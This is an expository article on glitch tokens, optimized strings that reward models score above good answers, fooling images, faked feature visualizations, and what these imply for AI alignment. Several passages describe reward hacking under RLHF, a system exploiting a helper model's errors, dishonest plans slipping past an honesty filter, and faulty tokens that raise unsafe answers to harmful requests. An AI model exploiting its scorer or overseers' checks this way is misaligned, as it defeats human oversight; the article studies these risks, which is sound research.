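| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 14 | 0.03% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 53 | 0.17% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
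| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

The first four rows support the explanation that these tokens result from training the tokenizer and the model on different text. Pythia and its tokenizer were both trained on the Pile. OLMo uses nearly the same tokenizer but was trained on other data, and it has 13 times as many confirmed tokens as Pythia. GPT-J reuses GPT-2's tokenizer and has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL.

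The counts also depend on the model. Gemma 2B has four times as many of these tokens as Gemma 7B, although both use the same vocabulary. For Qwen1.5, 83 percent of the tested tokens failed, so there are probably more among the 98 percent that weren't tested.

A single document can add tokens to a vocabulary. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for program code, published their tokenizer's data, and Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to one file that repeats a piece of Latin filler text written without spaces. Other anomalous tokens are left over from merging. The tokenizer had to create " TheNitrome" before it could build " TheNitromeFan", and the shorter token stays in the vocabulary although it hardly ever occurs alone. Developers also deliberately leave some tokens untrained as placeholders for later use.

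Other researchers detect these tokens in different ways. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) uses their tendency to cluster together, and *GlitchMiner* (2024) searches for tokens that make the model's predictions most uncertain.

### Anomalous tokens in current models

Recent models still have the problem. The gpt-oss models, whose weights OpenAI released in 2025, have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens that extends the one used for GPT-4o, according to the gpt-oss model card. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, found about 936 tokens with very short embeddings. Nearly all were reserved placeholders or bytes that valid text never contains, so ordinary users are unlikely to run into them.

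GPT-5 nevertheless failed to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" and wrote a word in Malayalam that apparently means "people". Training had evidently taught it something about the token's meaning but not how to reproduce it. Finke also asked GPT-5 to translate 50 Chinese tokens, many of them advertising phrases from gambling and adult websites. It understood some and consistently failed on others. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, translated all of them correctly, so the phrases themselves were not too hard to translate.

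*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models by asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters.

| Model | Failed to repeat | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.8% | 11.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3% | 13.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 7.9% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 17.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B failed to repeat 11,733 tokens in Tang and colleagues' test, while Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 for Llama 3 8B, which has the same vocabulary size. Tang and colleagues required an exact copy after a single instruction, whereas Land and Bartolo tested only 2 percent of the vocabulary and gave the model many examples to copy. The newer figures therefore include many tokens that a model has learned fairly well, and they do not show that the problem has grown.

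Tang and colleagues also repaired faulty tokens without changing the model. Their program replaces each faulty token with ordinary tokens that spell the same text. In one example, a model described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, but after the replacement it correctly described an icon library. On average, the method repaired 85 percent of the faulty tokens. When the researchers inserted faulty tokens into harmful requests, the repair reduced the share of unsafe answers from 23.4 percent to 6.1 percent.

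Not every reported "glitch" involves an anomalous token. Tang and colleagues cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* as an example from Claude Opus 5, but its trigger is the ordinary phrase "see the below" followed by a dash. The post suggests the model treats the phrase as unfinished text and continues it.

### Three sources of strangeness

An optimized string can look strange for three reasons, each suggesting a different test: it contains untrained tokens, it combines well-trained tokens in a senseless way, or it contains a token that fits the concept in a way the reader doesn't expect. An example of the third is "ejemplo", which looked out of place in the strings for the "for example" neuron but is Spanish for "example".

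| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained tokens | Ban all suspect tokens and repeat the search | The best score falls substantially |
| Senseless combination of trained tokens | Rearrange the string or replace words with synonyms | The score collapses, though the string made no sense to readers before the change either |
| Token that fits the concept | Put the token and related words into ordinary sentences | The score rises in most of the sentences |

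The first test needs several searches with the ban and several without it, because a single search often misses the maximum. All the searches should try the same number of candidates. A quicker check is to respell a suspect token with ordinary tokens, as Tang and colleagues do. If the score stays high, it doesn't depend on that token's embedding. A conventional reward model only outputs a score, so it can't repeat a token. Researchers would have to examine its embeddings or test the language model it comes from.

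More than one explanation can apply to the same string. Suppose good answers score 17, an unrestricted search finds gibberish that scores 40, and a search without untrained tokens reaches 35. The untrained tokens then account for only 5 of the 23 points by which the gibberish beats good answers.

### The reserved token in a reward-model string

One of the gibberish answers that Zhang and colleagues found repeats a reserved placeholder, which is an obvious candidate for what raises the score. But their conversion of Qwen's tokens into Llama's also favoured the placeholder, so it may be common in the string without adding much to the score.

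The string also contains the Cyrillic fragment "итися", which Land and Bartolo list among the confirmed under-trained tokens of Llama 3 70B. Banning only the placeholder would leave tokens like this available, so a proper test would ban every token that Land and Bartolo's method flags in the reward model.

Zhang and colleagues report no search with such a ban, and nobody else seems to have published one. In the closest published test, Melamed and colleagues banned tokens not found in English text, and their unreadable prompts worked about as well as without the ban. A simpler first step than a new search would be to replace each placeholder in the existing strings with a common word and score them again.

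Some existing results suggest that the placeholder isn't necessary. In the version with a shuffled vocabulary, the program left the special tokens in their places, so it had no such bias toward the placeholder, yet its strings scored even higher. However, those strings can contain rare code terms, which may also be poorly trained, so the result doesn't rule out a role for untrained tokens in general.

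Untrained tokens also don't seem to raise scores just by being present. At the rate that Land and Bartolo found for Llama 3 8B, a random string of 2,048 tokens contains about nine of them, and the random strings scored far below GPT-5's answers. The exhaustive search by Christian and colleagues included every untrained token as a one-word answer, but all ten reward models gave a real word the highest score. Neither result rules out that repeating one untrained token hundreds of times could raise a score.

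A model's response to an untrained token is little evidence of how well the model learned a concept from the text it did see. Most of the faulty tokens that Tang and colleagues tested caused no trouble when the same text was written with ordinary tokens. If gibberish still scored above good answers after untrained tokens were banned, that would be much stronger evidence against the reward model, because it would be misjudging text made of tokens it had seen many times.

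## How the results compare with images

Image networks have no vocabulary and so no untrained tokens, but unrestricted searches on them also produce meaningless inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) hoped to find recognizable pictures but got abstract patterns and static that a network labeled as familiar objects with more than 99 percent confidence.

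### Fooling images

The main target was AlexNet, a network trained to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 classes. The search imitated evolution by keeping, for each class, the picture that had received AlexNet's highest confidence for that class so far. The program then altered a randomly chosen picture and used the new version to replace the kept picture in any class where it received higher confidence.

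When the program altered each pixel separately, it produced static. The classifier's median confidence after 20,000 rounds was only 22 percent, but for 45 classes the program found static that the classifier labelled with at least 99 percent confidence. In another version, a small formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. The median confidence in this version reached 88 percent after 5,000 rounds.

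The patterned pictures had features related to their labels. The one for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" combines orange with the blue of water. People wouldn't guess the label, but once they know it, they can often see the connection. Many pictures repeat one element, and removing some copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. Text searches can also produce repetition. When Thompson and colleagues looked for prompts that make "dog" the next token, they had to ban "dog" from the prompt because the search otherwise often repeated it.

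Nguyen and colleagues suspect the cause is that a classifier learns the probability of each class given a picture, but not how probable the picture itself is. It divides all possible pictures among the classes, so the set of pictures it labels "starfish" can be far larger than the set of starfish photographs within it.

Some of the patterns also worked on other networks. Two copies of AlexNet with different random starting weights gave the same label to 64 percent of the patterned pictures, but both had confidence scores of at least 99 percent for only 6 percent of them. AlexNet and a network with a different design gave the same label to about a fifth of the pictures.

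Retraining on fooling images had mixed results. Adding 9,000 of them as an extra class cut one network's median confidence in newly evolved pictures from 88 to 12 percent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the extra class, so it had partly learned to recognize the drawing method. Fifteen rounds of retraining didn't help a network that classifies handwritten digits.

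### Priors that make pictures recognizable

A prior is a constraint or penalty that keeps a search close to what real inputs look like. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, started from noise and searched for a picture of a banana. This worked poorly until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. Their pictures of dumbbells included muscular arms, perhaps because the network's training images never showed a dumbbell without an arm.

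Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, arrange the options by strength.

| Prior | How it works | Result or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Noise and fine repetitive patterns |
| Smoothness | Penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the picture at each step | Also suppresses real edges |
| Robustness to shifts | Randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the picture before each step | Works best together with a smoothness prior |
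| Learned prior | Uses a second model of what real pictures look like | Hard to tell which model a detail comes from |
| Real pictures only | Picks the top examples from a dataset | May show things that merely accompany the cause |

A single optimized picture can still mislead. From one picture, a neuron seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers optimized several pictures at once and rewarded differences between them, the common element was fur-like texture. The photographs that activated the neuron included a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

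These methods work less well on newer networks. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found in *VITAL* that the resulting pictures are often repetitive and hard to read. The table shows how often the network itself and a separate model called CLIP assigned an optimized picture to the intended class. ResNet50 is an older design, and ViT-L-16 is a transformer, the design that language models also use.

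| Method | ResNet50: network itself | ResNet50: CLIP | ViT-L-16: network itself | CLIP on ViT-L-16 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximization with the 2017 method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| MACO, a 2023 refinement | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| Real photographs | | 69.1% | | 64.8% |

With the older methods, the network usually assigned the picture to some other class, although the search had raised the intended class's score. Görgün and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features in the pictures. VITAL adjusts a picture until the activations in several layers are distributed as they are for real pictures of the class, rather than maximizing the score. In a study with 58 people, its pictures were much easier to recognize. But they show what typically activates the target, so they can't be used to find out whether something strange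 would activate it more.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, also argue for looking at typical inputs instead of the maximum. They sample pictures with

probability ∝ p(picture) · e^(β · activation)

where p comes from a diffusion model trained on images. This is the formula for text generation guided by a reward model, with an activation in place of the reward.

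The argument against maxima is that the highest point of a distribution can be very unlike its typical members. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but it comes up only about three times in 10^16 attempts. Nearly all real sequences contain both heads and tails.

The researchers compared methods on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, at similar activations. Four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of pictures showed a common theme. The guided pictures averaged 2.92 and MACO's 1.92. The raters could not check whether the feature actually responded to the theme, and a diffusion model makes clear pictures of almost anything. Zhou, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

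### Whether the pictures help people

A better test is whether people who have seen the pictures can predict what a unit will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures that strongly or weakly activate a unit, then asked them to choose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

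| Pictures shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Optimized pictures | 82% |
| Real photographs | 92% |
| One optimized picture | 65% |
| One real photograph | 73% |

Participants did better with the optimized pictures than the 50 percent expected from guessing, but photographs helped them more. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople, and choosing units known for clear pictures made little difference. The test somewhat favours photographs, because participants had to judge other photographs.

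Optimized pictures helped people judge what activates a unit only about as much as photographs did in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). The paper tested the argument that optimized pictures isolate the cause of an activation, whereas a photograph of a dog's eye usually shows the rest of the dog too. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy that activated the unit more. They answered correctly 68 percent of the time after seeing optimized pictures, 66 to 67 percent after seeing photographs or other alternatives, and 60 percent without any of these images. However, the task was hard enough to leave little room for any method to do much better than the others.

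Researchers could run such a test on text by showing people either optimized strings or top dataset examples for an SAE latent and having them predict which of two new passages activates it more. The test doesn't require asking raters whether they find a string "interpretable".

### Pictures that a developer can fake

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, changed what a network's optimized pictures show while leaving its behaviour on photographs almost the same. Their method relies on a small classifier inside the network that outputs E = 1 for a photograph and E = 0 for a picture under optimization. Suppose F is a unit that responds to feathers and D is one that responds to donuts. The altered unit computes

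A = max(0, D − k · E) + max(0, F − k · (1 − E))

where k is very large. For a photograph, the first term is zero and A equals F. During a search, the second term is zero and A equals D. Someone who optimizes a picture for A gets a donut, although A responds only to feathers in photographs.

The researchers replaced D with a fixed pattern, which made the units' optimized pictures show the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. Another method needs no classifier, because optimized pictures usually activate a unit much more strongly than photographs do. It adds components that stay inactive until activation reaches that higher level. With this method, all 512 units in one layer gave nearly identical pictures, and accuracy did not change.

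Real photographs can also mislead. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) presents examples in which both the top photographs and the optimized pictures are misleading for a network modified with its method, ProxPulse.

Few developers would have a reason to do this, but Geirhos and colleagues found a related problem in ordinary networks, which process optimized pictures and photographs along largely different paths. They also prove that knowing a unit's highest and lowest activations, and the inputs that produce them, guarantees very little about its activations on other inputs. For any rule that predicts those activations, there is a network unit with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input, so no rule has a better worst case than always guessing the midpoint.

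The proof concerns the worst case. The 82 percent in Borowski's experiment shows that people can learn something from extremes in practice, presumably because real units are not the worst case. Neither the proof nor the formula for A depends on pixels, so both should apply to text. A language model could tell most optimized strings from ordinary writing by their perplexity, though fluent ones would be harder to detect.

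### Text and images on five points

| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Every pixel can change slightly | Each swap replaces a whole token; free vectors allow small steps but match no word |
| Changes too small to notice | Possible in all pixels at once | Rare, apart from extra spaces and look-alike characters |
| Meaningful share of the input space | Tiny, but every recognizable picture has countless near-copies | Tiny, and most single swaps leave a visible error |
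| What the prior does | Removes noise, at the risk of adding its own details | Favours common word sequences, which may still mean little |
| Certainty about the maximum | No guarantee | Complete for one token, none for long strings |

Small steps matter because an image has so many numbers to adjust. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose a score simply adds up these numbers, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If every number moves by 2/255 of its range in the helpful direction, the score rises by

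150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8

although people would hardly notice the change. If each number moves by the same amount in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel out and the score typically shifts by only 0.03. This is why a network can cope well with grainy photographs and still fail on a picture with optimized grain.

Real networks are not simple sums, but the effect is strong in them too. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports searches on 12 output units of a network designed to resist such changes. In these searches, pictures fairly close to a photograph could silence a unit, while very different pictures kept its activation the same.

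Meaningful inputs are extremely rare among both images and texts, since random pixels look like static and random tokens read like nonsense. But if each number in a picture can take five values that look the same, a single photograph has about 10^105,000 near-copies, while a reader would notice almost any swap of a single token in a short sentence.

Image searches may not find the maximum either. Olah and colleagues note that representing the image as a sum of waves instead of as pixels doesn't change the local maxima but can change which one the search reaches. Still, a gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change to a pixel far better than the effect of swapping a token. Image searches usually reach activations well above those of any photograph, whereas text searches sometimes don't exceed the top dataset example.

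### Gibberish and the human reader

An image of a dog can have small errors throughout and still look like a dog, because thousands of pixels show the dog, but a sentence may mention it in a single token. If a program replaces three words in "The brown dog ran across the lawn", the result might be "The brown Concat ran ;; the Tuesday", which no longer mentions a dog. If the program adds the same junk but keeps the original words, a patient reader can still recover the meaning, though most people would call both strings gibberish at first sight.

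That verdict partly reflects how people perceive text and images. GPT-4o solved about half of the arithmetic problems that Duan and colleagues had turned into what looks like nonsense to people. People may also read too much into optimized pictures, since a vague patch of fur and two eyes are enough to suggest a dog. This explanation doesn't apply to the gibberish that reward models score above good answers, because nobody has found anything in it that answers the prompt.

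Researchers could compare text and images on the same scale by showing people an optimized picture or string and asking them to pick its target from a list of ten. People might often pick correctly for a fooling image with red stitching or a string that contains "ejemplo".

### Why some feature maxima stay readable

The discreteness of text may also be an advantage. A text search can raise a score only by choosing whole tokens, so it can't combine thousands of invisible changes into a large effect, as an image search can. For many features, the most effective tokens may be ones that fit the concept. This could explain why some SAE latents have readable maxima without a fluency penalty, while image searches without a prior end in noise.

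This is only a hypothesis, though it is consistent with the free vectors that strongly activated BERT's neurons while resembling no word. But the targets also differ, since SAE latents tend to respond to one thing and the classic image experiments used neurons and whole classes. Discreteness clearly can't be the whole explanation, because reward models give high scores to gibberish. Those strings had up to 2,048 tokens, however, so many small effects could have added up.

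Three experiments would help to test the hypothesis:

- **Allow small steps in text.** A program could optimize vectors for the same SAE latents while keeping each one within a set distance of a real token. If the hypothesis is right, activations should rise sharply even at short distances, without the nearest tokens becoming more informative.
- **Remove small steps from images.** A program could assemble pictures from a fixed list of a few thousand photographic tiles, with no other prior. The results should be easier to recognize than ordinary optimized pictures. Since the tiles are themselves a kind of prior, a second run should add many copies of each tile with slightly different, invisible noise. If those copies let the search reach high activations with unrecognizable pictures, the small changes are to blame.
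- **Search harder.** Researchers could give the text search 10 and then 100 times as many candidates for each latent. If the strings become less readable as their activations rise, the earlier ones were readable because the search was weak.

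## What the extremes show about learned concepts

Optimized strings bear on a larger worry, that an AI system could learn human values from examples and still destroy what people value. The argument has four steps:

1. The trained scorer, such as a reward model, is the system's grasp of the concept.
2. The inputs that the scorer rates highest fall outside the concept.
3. A capable system that pursues the concept will seek out those inputs.
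4. It will therefore bring about things that people do not value.

If all four steps hold, the gibberish that reward models score above GPT-5's answers is a small, harmless preview of what a much more powerful system would do. But the experiments on optimized text mostly concern the second step, and the other three need separate evidence.

### Origins of the argument

An older essay, *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009), reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning trained scorers. It argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. One example is a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind values the feelings people enjoy but not what the feelings are about, so it feels that it has helped a friend without helping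 anyone. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one change to human values would do this much damage, but not that every change would.

Each of these minds lacks one value, as if someone had left an item off a list. Yudkowsky now expects a different failure. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) quotes a comment in which he calls current technology too crude for such a near miss. According to the comment, a system gets some of its goals roughly right on the training data, but "their max outside the training distribution is way different" from what people hoped. Similarly, reward models rank ordinary answers well but give their highest known scores to other inputs.

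Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They treat strange behaviour in extreme cases as evidence that a system is not pursuing what its developers intended. A superintelligent system would have options that no human or AI has ever had, so nearly all its choices would be extreme. They compare these choices to modern food, almost all of which is extreme by the standards of our distant ancestors.

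### What a single score leaves out

A reward model computes thousands of other numbers while producing its score, and they may contain information that the score doesn't reflect. A language model can also show that it understands a concept by explaining it, recognizing examples or writing new ones. In an interview with Carlsmith, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that even GPT-4 could explain why it would be bad to be a "paperclipper", an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

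Searching for the highest score tests only how a model ranks very unusual inputs. People can use the word "game" correctly without being able to name the most game-like activity.

Researchers could test whether a reward model that gives gibberish a high score still has the information needed to recognize it as gibberish. They could first ask the language model from which they built the reward model whether the text answers the prompt. If the language model labels the text as nonsense, the information was available before reward training, and the score doesn't reflect it. They could then train a second read-out on the reward model's internal state to see whether the information is still there.

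But understanding a concept doesn't make a system pursue it. Carlsmith mentions a common phrase for this, "the genie knows but doesn't care". RLHF trains on the reward model's score, and any explanation the same network could have given has no effect. So distinguishing the score from the concept weakens the claim that the model failed to learn the concept, but it doesn't make the score a safer target.

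Carlsmith still finds it encouraging that language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers train them to behave well. Later training can build on these concepts. Natural selection could not build on a concept of genetic fitness in the same way, because people had no such concept until recently.

### How far the maximum lies from the concept

The results of published searches vary by target. Reward models' highest-scoring single tokens, the most "positive" film reviews and the inputs that most strongly activated many SAE latents were all recognizably connected to the concept. But the highest-scoring input for "entailment" was a pair of unrelated word lists, and long searches against reward models found gibberish. Results also depend on the strength of the search. Where a weak search finds a readable input, a stronger one may find an unreadable input that scores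 higher.

Whether a maximum falls outside the concept also depends on the kind of error in the score. Let U be the real value of an option and S its learned score. If the two never differ by more than ε, then

U(top-scoring option) ≥ S(top-scoring option) − ε ≥ S(best option) − ε ≥ U(best option) − 2ε

If a score is never off by more than half a point, the real value of the top-scoring option is at most one point below that of the best option, however many options there are. This limit doesn't hold for a score that is right almost everywhere but badly wrong in a few places. Suppose options have real values from 0 to 10 and the score matches them exactly, except that one option in a million is worthless but scores 20. The table shows how likely a search that draws options at random is to find at least one of these bad options.

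| Options compared | Chance of including a bad option that scores 20 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

A test on 10,000 options would most likely find nothing wrong, but a system that picks the best of 10 million would almost certainly choose something worthless.

Carlsmith describes a general version of this idea, called extremal Goodhart. Two slightly different measures of value can agree well over a limited range of options but disagree over a much larger one. The option that scores highest on the wrong measure may then be no better, by the right measure, than one picked at random. Carlsmith accepts that this would probably ruin a future shaped by a system that pursues slightly wrong long-term goals extremely hard, but has not yet seen a rigorous argument for it.

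If small differences in values are disastrous under extreme optimization, people should also expect disaster from each other's values, and perhaps from their own values at another age. Carlsmith does not think this refutes the idea. AI systems may differ from people far more than people differ from each other, or people may have reason to worry about each other too.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues more hopefully that human values are a region rather than a single point, because people would probably disagree somewhat even after long reflection. If an AI system's values fell within that region, the result should be no worse on average than a future shaped by other people.

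Grace also doubts that a trained system would lack an entire value, such as boredom. Leaving one out is the sort of mistake people make when they write a list from memory, just as a child may draw a face without a nose. Networks trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. Grace shows eight unselected computer-generated faces, and all look normal.

Critics of the comparison answer that these networks produce typical faces, not the most face-like picture possible. Searching for the picture that an image classifier scores highest, with nothing to keep it realistic, often produces patterns or static. Both sides can be right about what networks learn. They disagree about whether a powerful system would use its concepts to produce typical examples or to search for the highest score.

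### Whether a capable system would find the errors

Some alignment researchers object that pursuing a goal is different from pursuing a high estimate of it. A climber can use an altimeter to see how much higher the summit is. Putting the altimeter in a jar and pumping out the air would raise the reading without bringing the climber any closer. Similarly, an AI system that wants to help people could use its learned concept of "helpful" to compare plans without searching for one that rates as helpful but isn't. If the system noticed such a plan, it would have a reason to reject it.

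The usual reply is that a system can find errors without searching for them. If it compares 10 million plans and picks the one with the highest estimate, it will probably pick one that it overrates, as in the table. It may not detect the error, because it has only its own estimates to go by. A system that compares a few plans similar to ones that have worked before runs much less risk than one that searches all possible plans.

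The climber comparison also applies only to a system that already has the right goal. RLHF training reinforces whatever raises the score, before the system has any settled goals. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, heavy optimization produced summaries full of "pls halp", although nobody had set out to fool the reward model.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers a related case, in which one AI system helps to train or check another. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper's errors if its training signal comes directly from the helper or if it understands its own situation, and less likely if its goal has little to do with the helper's output, as when the helper is a tool that inspects the main system's internals. By this standard, a reward model used for training is much more exposed to exploitation than one that only checks finished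 answers.

Carlsmith questions whether a safe system needs to maximize its concepts. Recognizing a cat in an unusual photograph is probably easier than creating the most cat-like image possible, because only the second involves searching for flaws in the concept. Image classifiers handle many unfamiliar photographs well, even though they misclassify optimized pictures that would not fool people. Carlsmith adds that a system able to cause a catastrophe would have to be far more reliable than these classifiers.

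In Carlsmith's view, a concept like honesty should work as a filter. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action available. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that has learned "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. Two honest people would also disagree about some far-fetched cases, and that alone is no reason to expect either of them to lie in an unfamiliar situation. The difference between schmonesty and honesty matters only if it appears in situations that the system will actually face.

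A filter can still fail when the search it limits has a different goal. Suppose a system looks for the most profitable plan that its filter accepts as honest, and dishonest plans tend to earn more. The search will then favour dishonest plans that the filter wrongly accepts. Carlsmith calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem and agrees that an imperfect concept is dangerous when it is the main restraint on a strong search for something else.

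Grace doubts that most useful systems will search so hard. Choosing the best option by a single measure in every situation takes more computation than any physical system has. Users may also prefer systems that are less thorough and more predictable. Grace imagines an AI that makes strategic plans for Walmart the way a manager would, without trying to manipulate everyone's brains for profit. If maximizing tends to cause disasters, it should also cause smaller problems first, giving users a reason to avoid it.

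Yudkowsky and Soares's point about new options suggests that a system could reach extremes without being especially single-minded. But the system may judge an unfamiliar option correctly, and if it errs, it may rate the option too low rather than too high. Carlsmith adds that developers may be able to introduce new options gradually. They could hold a system's ability fixed, train and test it at that level, and only then put it in situations where it could do serious harm.

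### From odd text to bad outcomes

A chatbot that writes gibberish is useless but not dangerous. The argument's conclusion requires a system that acts in the world and chooses actions by their expected results. The reward models in these experiments score text, so the searches are not direct evidence of how a learned measure would rank possible futures. A plan must also obey the laws of physics, whereas a program can put any token next to any other. Physical laws rule out many strange options, but they leave far too many for anyone to check.

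Carlsmith argues that a flawed concept leads to disaster mainly when a system wants some long-term outcome. The most "schmonest" action might differ greatly from the most honest one, but neither has to involve taking over the world. By contrast, power and resources help with nearly any long-term goal, good or bad. Grace similarly argues that a player who cares most about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. But Carlsmith expects that people will want some AI systems to pursue results over several years, so developers can't simply avoid long-term aims.

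Developers can also correct a system if they notice an error, and gibberish is easy to notice. A fluent answer that is subtly wrong could score just as well and go unnoticed for much longer, so the strangest strings may be the least worrying errors in practice.

### The most wonderful ten words

A person asked for the most wonderful ten-word string would probably write a sentence about love or the birth of a child. It would read much better than the best 19-token answer a program found for a small reward model, which included praise for "authentic Love" and ended with "Cheers friend!" But the person would choose from a few sentences, while the program tried thousands of strings and kept whatever raised the score.

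A closer equivalent would be to ask a chatbot the same question, and it would also write a normal sentence. Carlsmith found that AI systems asked for a maximally cat-like image produce quite reasonable ones. Carlsmith is unsure, but leans toward gradient search as the better test of what best fits a system's concept, since people don't always know what tastes best to them either.

In a fairer version of the experiment, a program would show strings to a person, record a rating for each, keep the best and swap words. One of the token-swap searches described earlier scored 76,800 candidates. At five seconds each, a person would need about 107 hours, or 13 eight-hour days. The search would probably not end in gibberish, because the person would notice that a string was meaningless and give it a low rating. But tiredness and mood would affect the ratings, and the search would tend to keep strings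 rated highly by accident. It would also have no gradient to guide it. As Carlsmith notes, nobody knows how human the results of a gradient search on a person would look.

The result could change if the program measured the person's emotional reaction instead. Few ten-word messages could be more wonderful to a parent waiting in a hospital than "The tests were wrong and your daughter will be fine," but the message is cruel if it is false. A search for the strongest reaction would favour convincing good news whether or not it was true, even though the parent understands what "wonderful" means. The parent would take back the verdict on learning the truth, whereas a reward model gives the same string the same score unless someone retrains it.

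### Concepts without a sensible maximum

Some concepts have an obvious extreme, such as a completely bald head. For many others, the most extreme case is a poor example or useless. The spiciest possible dish would be inedible, and the friendliest possible email would be unsettling. If a search for "friendly" returns such an email, the model may have learned the concept correctly, and the mistake was to maximize it.

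This excuse works for measures of tone or topic, but not for a reward model. A reward model's score is supposed to measure how good an answer is overall, so it should already penalize excessive friendliness, and it is wrong if it is highest for gibberish.

Animals show that evolved preferences can also peak outside the conditions that shaped them. A bird may prefer an oversized artificial egg to its own, even though no bird lays such an egg. Ice cream may be a human equivalent. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the same food to make the opposite point, that the preferences of virtually all living things are extremely normal. People like ice cream, for instance, but not jet engine fuel.

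The oversized egg exaggerates a feature of real eggs, much as "** LOVE **" exaggerates a good one-word answer. This suggests that a preference can peak outside its normal range and still be recognizably connected to its purpose. But biologists can test only a limited number of artificial eggs, and cooks work with ingredients that people can safely eat, so neither comes close to searching every possible object. Jet fuel is not the result of a search for good taste, so people's dislike of it is more like the low scores that reward models give to random tokens, and those low scores did not rule out high-scoring gibberish.

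People can also enjoy ice cream without thinking that a good life consists of eating it. Appetite is only one of the things that guide their choices, and they can overrule it. An AI system that relied on a single learned score would have no other basis for overruling that score.

### Which conclusions follow

A single string can prove that a score is unreliable, but no single string can prove that it is reliable.

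| Finding | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish scores above good answers | The scorer is unsafe as the sole target of an unconstrained search | The model did not learn the concept |
| A search returns a fitting, readable string | This search found no error | No error exists |
| The best of all single tokens is a fitting word | No single token scores higher on this prompt | Longer answers and other prompts are safe |
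| Text steered by a classifier stays sensible | The classifier and the language model work together at this strength | The classifier would work without the language model |
| The strings that most activate a feature share a theme | The feature responds to that theme | The feature responds to nothing else |

None of these findings by itself shows that an AI system would search for a scorer's errors. Whether it would depends on how developers train the system and how it makes decisions.

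A search that finds no error provides little information about strings it did not try. If someone tests n random strings and finds no errors, the share of errors among all strings is, with 95 percent confidence, below about 3/n. For 76,800 strings, the limit is 1 in 25,600. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10^61 twelve-token strings, so as many as 8 × 10^56 could still be errors. A search guided by gradients is more likely than random testing to find an error, but it gives no such limit if it finds none.

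A failed search can be misleading, as image research has shown. The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a defence for image classifiers that appeared at a top computer security conference. When an attacker followed the gradient in the direction that should have caused more errors, the classifier became more accurate. The speaker therefore reversed the direction by changing one character in the code. The classifier's accuracy was about 92 percent on normal images but only about 5 percent under this attack.
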